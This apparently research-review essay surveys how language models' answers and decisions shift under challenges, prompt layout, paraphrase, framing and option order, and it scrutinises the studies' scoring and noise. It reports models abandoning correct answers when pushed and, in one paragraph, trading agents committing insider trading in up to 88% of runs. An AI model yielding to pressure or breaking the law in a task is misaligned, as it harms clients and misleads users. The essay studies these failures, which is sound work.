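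Whether yielding improves accuracy also depends on how often the challenger is right. Let q be the share of challenged answers that were right to begin with, c the rate at which the model replaces wrong answers with right ones, and m the rate at which it replaces right answers with wrong ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − q)c − qm

Kim and Khashabi found that when told "The answer should be C", models corrected 92.9% of their wrong answers (c) and abandoned 75.7% of their right ones (m). At those rates, accuracy rises only if fewer than 55% of the challenged answers were right. When the models compared the two answers side by side, the limit was about 64%. Even indiscriminate yielding raised accuracy in this study because its questions were split almost evenly between right and wrong first answers, but it would lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right.

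Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a changed verdict can't be scored as right or wrong. Wang and Koch argue that models should revise their views based on the strength of the reasons, not on who holds a view or how many people do. In their experiments, a lone dissenting model often moved toward the view its three peers shared. Those peers also gave arguments, so some of the movement may have been justified.

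Training a model only to resist persuasion can make it refuse good arguments too. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on examples of rejecting misinformation. On safety questions, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 94.2% to 0.7%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 71.7% to 1.2%. When the training also included examples of accepting valid corrections, the model abandoned 14.0% of its right answers and corrected 70.3% of its wrong ones. On knowledge questions, the model still abandoned 73.5% of its right answers after the same mixed training. Models may learn what a safe answer looks like more easily than they learn to recognise a false claim about medicine or law.

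Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models to resist persuasion, using attempts that had previously succeeded. GPT-4o mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%, while both Llama models stayed below 14%. Instructing GPT-4o mini to maintain correct answers raised its resistance to 95.0% without fine-tuning. All the arguments in this test were misleading, so a model that had learned to reject every challenge would have scored just as well.

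## The case that formatting sensitivity is overstated

A benchmark score depends on both the model's answers and the program that reads them. If a new layout leads a model to write "Answer: C" instead of "The answer is C", and the program recognises only the second form, measured accuracy falls even though the model still chooses C. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported sensitivity to prompts to this kind of error.

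### How scoring turns right answers into wrong ones

Many multiple-choice benchmarks take the most likely first token among A, B, C and D as the model's answer, regardless of what the model writes. This works if the model is about to write a letter. But one of Hua and colleagues' prompts specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows it starts with "I". If "I" has a probability of 98% and the four letters share a small part of the rest, the most likely letter may be only weakly related to the option the model would go on to name.

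*My Answer is C* (2024) compared instruction-tuned models' first-token probabilities with their written answers and found that the two often did not match. The probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers were. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that where the two disagreed, the written answers changed less when the question was reworded.

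Other programs search the written answer for a fixed pattern, and small differences in layout can make them fail. The standard program for MMLU-Pro, whose patterns *ABCD* (2026) describes, looks for "answer is" followed by a space and a letter. It reads "The answer is (C)" correctly but misses "The answer is: C" because of the colon. When its other searches fail, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. In the reply "The answer is: C, since I can rule out the rest", that letter is the word "I", so the program would record option I and mark a correct answer wrong.

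Such failures affect some models more than others. The main pattern in *ABCD* matched over 95% of most models' outputs but only about 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. Researchers still handle unreadable answers differently. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-4o mini extracts the chosen letter, with fixed patterns as a fallback. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) tries several patterns and counts an answer as incorrect if none match.

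### Scoring the same benchmarks with a model judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven models: four small open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the reply format. The researchers scored the responses with the usual programs where these existed, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash check each response against the correct answer.

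Gemma-2-9B had the widest reported accuracy range. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored between 25% and 90% under the usual scoring, depending on the template. Guessing among four options would give 25%. With the model judge, Gemma's accuracy averaged 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. Gemma evidently gave mostly correct answers whichever template was used.

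The usual scoring also made model rankings unstable. Changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. The table gives the average correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means every template ranks the models identically.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model judge, same models | Model judge, all seven models |
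|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.40 or 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper reports 0.40 for NarrativeQA in its text but 0.59 in its table, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. The usual scoring program for NarrativeQA counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, has no usual scoring program, and the judge's rankings on it had a correlation of 0.81.

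The first two columns of figures are the fairest to compare because they use the same models. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the four open models still varied a good deal between templates. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation partly because they score well above the open models and so rank at the top under most templates.

On the multiple-choice tests, switching to the judge also meant scoring written answers instead of label probabilities. Much of the gain may come from reading what the model wrote, which a better program could also do. The MATH results support this, since the judge brought almost no improvement over the usual program, which already checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent.

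Rescoring also made an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, more stable, so newer models don't explain the stability. When Hua and colleagues rescored it, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 14 points to 2. But they didn't rescore the layouts behind Sclar and colleagues' 76-point gap, so nobody knows how much of that gap is due to scoring. In Sclar and colleagues' own comparison, scoring by label probabilities was less sensitive to layout than matching the written answer, so neither method is always the more sensitive one.

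Three students also checked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, reading one model's answers under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates hardly matter. But at least one template changed the result on 27% of questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA.

Twelve templates give each question many chances to change, so two templates chosen at random would disagree less often. For answers that are right or wrong, their rate of disagreement is

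(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

where p is accuracy and κ is Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The students' results give a κ of 0.81, so the rate can't exceed about 9%. That is far from the picture of models that change their answers at every line break, but it isn't zero. Average accuracy hides these changes. Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved, yet the templates changed the result on 14% of the sampled questions.

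### Whether model judges are stable

A model judge may itself be sensitive to how its instructions are presented. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each item came with two instructions meant to ask the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges saw each version twice, so the researchers could subtract ordinary noise:

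agreement lost = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between reworded prompts

| What the judge decided | Items | Agreement lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | 250 | 5.7 |
| Which of two responses is better | 130 | 4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 250 | 3.4 |

These averages exclude results from judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, the researchers could show that the loss exceeded 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect, only for coherence and truth. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, since it fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high and low.

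This reply to Hua and colleagues is weaker than it may seem. Their judge received the same instructions for answers from every template, so sensitivity to those instructions would not by itself make the templates look alike. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang reworded the instructions but not the judged text, so they didn't test whether a judge prefers particular answer layouts. Comparing an answer with a supplied key is also easier than rating coherence. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the students overall (kappa 0.92), though less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67), where the students also disagreed more with one another.

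Model judges are less reliable when there is no answer key and the choice is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. At temperature 0, the rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. A differently worded judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

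Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than in a typical evaluation. He also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so the 13.6% combines order effects with random variation. Some of the five changed majorities may be due to chance, because a majority of 20 trials is unstable when the judge is almost evenly split.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven LLM judges four versions of each set of instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The judges rated summaries, dialogues, chatbot responses and images on 20 criteria in total. The researchers then used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each item's underlying quality from all its ratings. A consistent judge should group items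 of similar quality under the same rating, whichever version of the instructions it reads. The researchers measured how much the tightness of these groups varied between versions, where 0 meant no variation and 0.10 was the most they would accept.

No judge met this standard on all 20 criteria. When GPT-4o mini rated summaries, the variation was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for consistency. Clearer instructions sometimes helped. With detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's variation when rating the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.01. These figures don't give the share of ratings that changed, and they combine line breaks with typos and synonyms. They are evidence that small edits to a prompt can affect a judge, but not that layout has more effect than wording.

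Averaging many verdicts can make a judge's rankings much steadier. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judges scored each solution to research-level mathematics problems 64 times. The average scores ranked the solutions almost identically under different judging prompts, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.96. Researchers comparing many answers can therefore average away much of the instability, though this doesn't help anyone who relies on a single verdict.

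### Which findings the criticism reaches

Hua and colleagues' criticism applies most directly to accuracy benchmarks that rely on label probabilities or rigid text matching. It is also relevant to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's flip rate for free-form answers, which depended on how another model sorted those answers.

The criticism doesn't explain why a clearly stated choice would change when two options swap places. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' audit, the typed decision models returned one of the listed options, so there was no written answer for a program to misread. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates always listed the options in the same order, so their results aren't evidence that order has little effect.

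Even an effect that comes from label probabilities can matter in practice. Some typed decision models return those probabilities to the user as the decision. If changing a label from "A" to "1" alters them, the user gets a different result, even if the underlying model would have written the same answer both times.

Unreadable output can also be a real failure when another program has to use it. A human reader might work out what a malformed tool call was meant to do, but the software can't run it. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could call software tools correctly. Malformed output caused 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures but less than 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

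### Why a flip rate needs a noise floor

Correct scoring leaves a further problem, because a model may change its answer by chance. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out how chance and a real effect combine. Let p₀ be the probability that a model approves an application under the original prompt, and p₁ the probability under the changed prompt. With one run of each, the two decisions differ with probability

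p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The bracketed terms are the rates at which two runs of the same prompt would disagree, so half their sum is the average noise floor. The real effect adds only the square of its size to that floor, so a shift of 10 points raises the flip rate by 1 point.

Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance of approval from 50% to 60%. The expected flip rate, meaning how often the original and changed prompts give different answers, is 50%. Two runs of the original prompt would also differ 50% of the time, so the flip rate doesn't reveal the effect. If the chance rises from 2% to 12% instead, the expected flip rate is 13.5%, compared with about 4% for two runs of the original prompt. The chance of approval rises by 10 points in both cases. A flip rate alone therefore can't show whether a change had an effect, and a rate no higher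 than that between two runs of the original prompt doesn't rule one out.

Researchers also can't assume a typical noise floor. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues had a model make medical decisions about 16 invented patients and repeated each case ten times. Two runs disagreed 2.2% of the time on whether to move a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% of the time on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A flip rate of 10% after a change of layout would be strong evidence of an effect in the steadiest model but could be chance in the noisiest.

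Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that formatting effects can be small when the noise is low. They gave three models 150 tool-calling tasks in four versions, which changed the spacing or added neutral labels or generic instructions. Average accuracy varied by no more than 2 points for any model. The reported spreads imply that any two versions gave different results in 0.3% to 4.4% of cases. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the range was 2.7% to 4.4%, while its ten reruns of the unchanged tasks imply that chance would account for differences in at most 1.5% of cases. The changes therefore did affect Gemini's results, but only in a few cases.

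Subtracting the noise floor can still understate a very noisy judge's sensitivity to wording, because the judge has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches. On coherence, its agreement with itself was 99.8% in direct runs and 68.4% in the harness. Rewording reduced agreement by 20.6 points in direct runs but by only 12.4 in the harness, which would make the less reliable setup look less sensitive to wording.

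## Whether paraphrase, tone and framing count as form or meaning

Rewording is hard to classify as either form or meaning. The decisions it flips are evidence that models depend on presentation if it counts as form, but that they respond to what a text conveys if it counts as meaning. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered their stories, for example, changing the viewpoint flipped more verdicts than persuasion cues did, while surface edits flipped fewer than either. Form therefore changed more verdicts than persuasion in that study only if a new viewpoint counts as form.

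Researchers who test rewording usually intend to keep the meaning the same, but some check this much more carefully than others. The check matters because if rewording adds or removes a fact, the new request may deserve a different answer.

### Rewording and formatting compared

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, made five kinds of change to questions in school arithmetic, competition mathematics and general knowledge. Two reworded the question, by paraphrasing all of it or by substituting synonyms. The other three, which they call presentation changes, reordered words or clauses, altered spacing and capitals, or inserted irrelevant text. Ten models answered the questions, sometimes by reasoning step by step and sometimes as agents that alternate between reasoning and actions. Each combination of model, subject and answering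 method is one cell. Eight more cells, in which a different model wrote the changes, bring the total to 68.

For each cell, Zhang and Guo calculated

gap = average flip rate for the two rewordings − average flip rate for the three presentation changes

The average gap was 18.9 points. Rewording might flip more answers because it alters more of the text, so the researchers also measured the edit distance of every change, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace, relative to the length of the text. They sorted the changes in each cell into ten groups by edit distance and kept equal numbers of rewordings and presentation changes from each group. After this matching, the gap was 19.7 points and was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

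This evidence that wording matters more than layout is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and Guo also report several checks that the result failed or only partly passed.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Match on other measures of size | Gap of 18.9 to 20.9 points |
| Use only the 48 cells without Qwen models | Gap of 11.1 points |
| Relate the gap to the type of task and the model's accuracy, allowing for the small number of models | No reliable relationship |
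| Compare problems that have several routes to the answer with those that have one | No reliable difference in any subject |
| Have a model from another family write the changes | Cells no longer rank in the same order (correlation 0.14) |
| Use a second model judge | Moderate agreement (kappa 0.50), and a positive gap in only 20 of 36 cells |
| Test an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B | Average gap of 0.8 points |

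If the 48 cells without Qwen average 11.1 points, the other 20 must average about 40 points. A small Qwen model wrote the main set of changes and another did the judging, so part of the gap may be specific to the Qwen family.

The result for the eleventh model is the most damaging. When it reasoned step by step about arithmetic, presentation changes flipped 11.3% of its answers and rewording flipped 9.2%. Zhang and Guo point out that a capable model rarely changes its answer, so the gap between the two rates can only be small. But they compare it with 28 cells from their original set of models, and only 14 of those had a positive gap. If these cells are among the 68, this conflicts with the main result, where all but four gaps were positive.

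Paraphrasing can also change what a question asks, unlike adding extra spaces. A model screened out versions that seemed to ask a different question, but a small model that paraphrases an arithmetic problem can easily drop a condition or garble a quantity. If another model then answers the altered question correctly, it counts as inconsistent. According to *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions, free paraphrasing is also a confounded test because it can improve accuracy, so some of the changed answers may be corrections.

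Only the changes to spacing and capitals are strictly surface formatting, and severity matching probably removed most of them. Their average edit distance was 0.078, compared with 0.257 for synonyms and 0.480 for paraphrases, so few rewordings were small enough to pair with them. The 19.7-point difference is mostly between rewording and the other two changes, shuffled clauses and irrelevant text. Zhang and Guo note that all five changes formally preserve meaning and that their labels only describe which words each change targets. Their result therefore also fits the view that rewording is a stronger change of form.

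Effects were much larger for some models in an insider-trading test. Seven models played a trading agent whose company is close to bankruptcy and who receives an illegal tip about a coming merger. Researchers altered the scenario in 36 ways and ran each version 300 times. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip, but three of the other four models never broke the law under one version and broke it in 70% to 88% of runs under another. Changes in punctuation and layout affected the results, but changes in wording generally had larger effects.

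Like the 76-point spread in Sclar and colleagues' work, these figures compare the most extreme versions. The rewrites also changed details as well as wording. In one published example, the tip comes from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", the announcement is now due "tomorrow", and the stock has lost 8% instead of 7%. The researchers describe no independent check that such versions were equivalent, and a trader could reasonably care about the timing and the source.

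The company's name is a cleaner test, because it has no bearing on whether the trade is legal. Llama-3.3-70B broke the law in 88.3% of runs when it worked for "Phoenix Asset Management" and 43.0% when it worked for "Meridian Partners". With 300 runs of each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pure form can therefore have a very large effect on a model whose behavior already varies from run to run.

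### The same facts with different values

*Framing Matters* aims to separate framing from ordinary paraphrase. It collects 24,070 two-way choices from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, and reframes each choice in up to three ways. Value-laden narration retells the scenario so that a value such as security or independence stands out. Temporal framing stresses either the immediate or the distant consequences of an option. Vivid wording describes an option as a scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

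The table shows flip rates for three small models. The rates in brackets are for plain paraphrases of the same parts of the text. Each decision is the majority result of ten runs.

| Framing | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
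| Vivid wording | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-laden narration flipped about twice as many decisions as paraphrase, while vivid wording flipped no more than paraphrase did. Drama alone seems to have little effect on these models, which fits Chun and Elkins's results with hardship stories.

The comparison between framing and paraphrase is somewhat uneven. The researchers first recorded which option a model preferred and then wrote the frame to favour the other one, whereas the paraphrases favoured neither. A push toward the rejected option will naturally flip more decisions than a change with no direction. The conference abstract, *FRAGILE*, adds that flips consistently follow the intended direction of the frame, but they could hardly go any other way when there were only two options and every frame favoured the rejected one. The researchers could have measured a directed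 shift by assigning frames to options at random.

To check that the rewrites preserved the facts, GPT-4.1 mini scored each one from 1 to 5, and three human annotators rated a sample. Value-laden narration had the largest effect but also preserved the facts least well, averaging 4.4 compared with 4.9 for the other two kinds. The pass mark was 3, which allowed a rewrite to add or remove one or two peripheral details. A rewrite could also pass with one clear instance of explicit advocacy, which is closer to a persuasion cue than to framing.

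Even rewrites with perfect scores could change the facts. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. The original describes the harm to the child and the child's family. The rewrite that stresses security leaves out the family and calls the sacrifice the "singular, guaranteed path" to saving future lives. The original already presented the sacrifice as certain to work, but not as the only option. Someone who changes their mind after learning that there is no alternative is responding to a new fact.

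Changing the timing can also change the facts of a case. In medical triage, temporal framing flipped 55% to 79% of decisions, compared with 12% to 42% for paraphrase. In moral dilemmas it flipped 10% to 26%, and in two of the three models it flipped fewer decisions than paraphrase did. This pattern makes sense if models treat "right now" as a sign of medical urgency, which someone doing triage should look for. *Framing Matters* is therefore good evidence that slanted wording affects these small models more than neutral paraphrase does, but the size of the difference is partly due to the study's design and to some framings that changed the facts.

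### Tone and writing style

How patients and customers write can reveal something about their situation. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered cancer patients' messages and health questions from Reddit in nine ways. Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or receive resources such as a test. The table shows how much six of the alterations shifted the recommendations, in percentage points relative to the unaltered messages.

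| Change | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Receive resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Colourful language had the largest effect on all three recommendations, although the margins of error for managing at home overlap with those for extra spaces. The order changes when the direction of the effect is measured. For clinic visits, extra spaces reduced the recommended care by 4.0 points and colourful language by 3.8, so formatting that carried no information steered patients away from clinics about as much as a dramatic tone did.

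The researchers protected the clinical content by leaving out sex-specific conditions, such as ovarian cancer, and by keeping the changes small. A simple program added the spaces, typos and exclamation marks, so those changes are easy to check. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages in colourful or uncertain language. Its colourful versions were 10% to 15% longer and may have changed how severe the symptoms sounded. Patients often convey severity through tone, and a doctor learns something about a pain from reading that it is unbearable. It is therefore harder to call the effect of colourful language an error than the effect of extra spaces.

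Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used stricter controls to study complaints about US financial firms. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each rewrote the complaints in 36 styles that combined different ages, locations, education levels and social statuses, with instructions to preserve every fact. Priest then had both models and Jev choose a remedy from three tiers: no action, a non-monetary action or money.

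GPT-4o mini offered slightly better remedies for complaints written in a college-educated style than for those in a high-school style, a difference of 0.032 of a tier. A statistical breakdown linked 0.014 of this gap to delivery, such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness, 0.010 to how the complaint was organised, and 0.002 to content, such as the evidence cited. Delivery accounted for about seven times as much of this gap as content did, and about four times as much of the gap for social status.

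These ratios come from rewrites that held the content almost constant, so content could explain little of the variation in remedies. They don't show that delivery has four to seven times as much influence as the facts. Facts mattered far more than style when Priest changed them. When he added a documented bank error and a financial loss, for instance, remedies rose by 0.76 to 1.17 tiers. The difference between strengthened and weakened complaints was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest gap between styles, depending on the system.

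Style still changed some individual outcomes. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o mini, 6.3% from GPT-5 mini and about 3% from Jev. Chance may account for much of this, since 2.8% of GPT-4o mini's remedies changed when Priest later resubmitted identical texts.

Priest's tests of Jev also compare wording with option order. Scoring the same text twice moved an average of 2.1 points of probability between remedies. Reversing the options moved 5.8, and using another model's rewrite in the same style moved 9.1. Wording therefore had more effect than order on Jev, a current typed decision model, which supports the direction of Zhang and Guo's result but not its size.

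Of these studies, Priest's most thoroughly checks whether the rewrites changed the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, which took no part in the decisions, compared the originals with the rewrites. Each flagged at least 98% of the rewrites in which Priest had deliberately changed the facts. Among the ordinary rewrites, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change in 3.3% and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. After Priest excluded the flagged rewrites and those with altered dollar amounts, disagreement about money was still 94% of its previous level for GPT-4o mini and 92% for Jev. Changed facts therefore probably don't explain most of the instability, although the estimate for Jev is imprecise.

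### Asking whether someone should or should not act

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun changed the grammar of a proposal instead of its vocabulary. The April 2026 version covers 23 models and 14 ethical scenarios. In one scenario, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, which he can't otherwise afford. The models agreed or disagreed with a proposal written in one of four forms. The table uses the robbery as an example, but its figures are average agreement rates across all the scenarios, calculated from the published results.

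| Proposal | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| They should not rob the store | 60% | 73% | 20% |
| They should save their daughter even if they must rob the store | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not save their daughter if they must rob the store | 39% | 51% | 3% |

Elkins and Chun count agreement with a positive proposal, or disagreement with a negative one, as endorsing the action. They then calculate an index for each model and scenario:

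index = highest endorsement rate among the four forms − lowest endorsement rate

The index averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (complete consistency) to 1 (the greatest possible inconsistency). Some of this is due to chance, since with 30 runs per form, a model that was evenly split on all four forms would still score about 0.19 on average.

By this count, the small open models endorsed the action 80% of the time when the proposal said "should not". Elkins and Chun suggest that these models attend to "rob the store" and overlook "not". But a model that overlooked "not" would agree with the last two proposals about equally often, and the small models agreed with them 46% and 3% of the time. A tendency to answer "disagree" explains the results at least as well. A model that always disagreed would score 1 in every scenario, and OLMo 3 7B's average was 1.00. Huang found similar leanings toward "yes"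 or "no" in larger models. Neither explanation implies that the small models favour robbery, since they rejected it 71% of the time when the proposal was positive.

The four proposals aren't fully equivalent either. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently reject both "they should" and "they should not". Someone can also reject the last proposal because abandoning the daughter sounds cruel, even if they don't approve of theft. Elkins and Chun treat the proposals as logically equivalent after reversing the answers to the negative ones, but acknowledge that the forms may suggest different things to a reader.

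Adding "not" reverses what "agree" means, so this experiment belongs with task setup more than with paraphrase. It shows that asking a model, especially a small one, whether it agrees or disagrees can be a poor way to learn what it favours. Some models did well, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00.

### Why changes are hard to match for size

Matching layout and wording changes by severity requires a common measure of size, and none of the available measures works well. Changing "The patient can wait" to "The patient can't wait" adds two characters, for an edit distance of 2/22, or about 0.09. Putting the original sentence in capitals replaces 16 of its 20 characters, for a distance of 0.80. By this measure, capitalizing the sentence is almost nine times as large a change as reversing the medical advice.

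Zhang and Guo also matched changes by how similar the original and altered texts were, using a model that represents meaning as a list of numbers. This creates a different problem, because a perfect measure of meaning would give every layout change a distance of zero, and only rewordings that also kept the meaning would match. In practice, the matching depends on the measure's errors.

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) tests another candidate measure, the change in surprisal, which is based on how improbable each token is according to a model. When researchers altered models' written reasoning, this measure was especially high for paraphrases that kept the substance, because they changed tokens throughout the text. It had a weak negative correlation with the true strength of the changes.

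Setting character changes and paraphrasing to the same percentage doesn't make them comparable, because altering 10% of a text's characters is not the same amount of change as paraphrasing 10% of the text. *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (2025) reports that random character changes at a 10% level lowered performance on security logs by less than 5%, while paraphrasing lowered it much more. But the paraphrases were also meant to introduce misleading or shifted context, so the drop doesn't show that wording matters when meaning stays the same.

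A better approach is to compare effects with the effect of a change that ought to matter, as Priest did with the facts of a complaint. Finding that a new layout moves a decision one hundredth as much as a documented bank error does is informative even without knowing how many characters each one changed. Researchers can also sample changes in proportion to how often they occur in real requests. This gives no general measure of strength, but a company can use it to learn whether its users' wording or its own templates cause more inconsistency.

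### Form, framing and added claims

Three categories would separate most of these cases better than a choice between form and meaning. The first contains changes that add or remove something the original stated. The second contains changes that keep the same content but use wording that favours a particular answer, which readers can identify when they see both versions. The third contains all other changes.

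| Category | Statements | Favours an answer | Example in a loan request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Same | No | Facts in a table instead of a paragraph, or "asks for" instead of "requests" |
| Framing | Same | Yes | "Paid 9 of 10 bills on time" instead of "paid 1 of 10 bills late" |
| Added claim | Different | Either | "A senior underwriter recommends approval" |

Under this scheme, neutral paraphrase, extra spaces and the trading firm's name all count as form. Telling the story from a new viewpoint counts as framing if all the details stay the same. Calling something the "singular" path to saving civilisation adds a claim, and so does a word like "unbearable" if the patient had reported only pain. Emotional appeals usually add claims too, whether or not those claims are relevant to the decision.

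People or models still have to apply the two questions, and they will disagree about some cases. Priest's two auditors flagged very different sets of rewrites, and their agreement on the ordinary ones had a kappa of only 0.16. Researchers can report results both with and without the disputed rewrites.

Sorting changes this way weakens the most striking figures on both sides. The evidence for form no longer includes new viewpoints or the rewritten insider-trading tips, and the evidence for persuasion loses its highest price-equivalent, which measured a framing effect. The evidence that framing is a separate influence is stronger, since value-laden narration flipped more decisions than plain paraphrase in all three models in *Framing Matters*. To rank all three categories fairly on the same cases, researchers would need to aim the framing and the added claims at the same randomly chosen option.

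## What happens inside the model when a decision flips

Swapping two options and adding an expert's endorsement can both flip a decision, but a swap helps whichever option moves into the favoured position, while an endorsement helps one particular option. A simple formula for a choice between two options makes the difference clearer. It is an illustration, not a description of how any real network computes its answer:

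P(X) = σ(m + b + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

P(X) is the probability of choosing option X. The decision margin, m, is how far X's score exceeds the other option's without any effect from position or persuasion. The bias from X's position or label is b, and c is how much a persuasion cue shifts the score toward X. The function σ converts the sum m + b + c into a probability, and a sum of 0 gives 50%.

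Suppose that being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's total and being listed second subtracts 0.5.

| Case | m | c | P(X) when X is first | P(X) when X is second | Does a swap flip the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Clear decision | 3 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.92 | No |
| Close call, cue for X | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.62 | No |
| Clear decision, strong cue against X | 3 | −2.8 | 0.67 | 0.43 | Yes |

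Swapping the options reverses the sign of the position bias, b, but not of the cue's effect, c, so counterbalancing cancels most of b but not c.

In this model, a swap flips the choice whenever m + c is smaller in magnitude than b. A cue can therefore move a close decision far enough from a tie that order no longer changes it, and a strong cue can move a clear decision close enough to a tie that order determines it. Margins may also explain why decisions under explicit lending rules were stable while verdicts on Reddit conflicts changed easily.

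### Order effects, uncertainty and the number of options

If the formula is roughly right, order should matter most when the model is unsure. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Qwen3-8B sort bank customers' requests and newsgroup posts into 2 to 20 categories, then repeating each question with the options shuffled. About 5% of answers changed when there were two options, rising to 17.0% for the bank requests and 18.7% for the posts when there were 20.

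They also asked the model about each option alone, as a yes-or-no question, to measure its certainty without any influence from order. The table shows how often shuffling the options changed the model's answer to a 20-option question, grouped by the top option's share of the probability in the yes-or-no test.

| Top option's probability when scored alone | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than 33% |
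| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or above | 7% |

Adding options made the model less certain. As the number of options rose from 2 to 20, the share of questions in the most certain group fell from 82% to 43%, and the share below 0.9 rose from 7% to 24%. Applying the table's flip rates to these shares predicts flip rates of about 10% for two options and 17% for 20. The prediction for 20 options is close to the observed rate, but the prediction for two is twice the observed rate, possibly because a random shuffle leaves two options in their original order half the time.

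The difficulty of the question can matter more than the number of options. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, shuffling the options changed 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers tested as a typed decision model, shuffling changed 27.7% of answers on MMLU-Pro but only 5.9% on the bank requests, which have 20 options.

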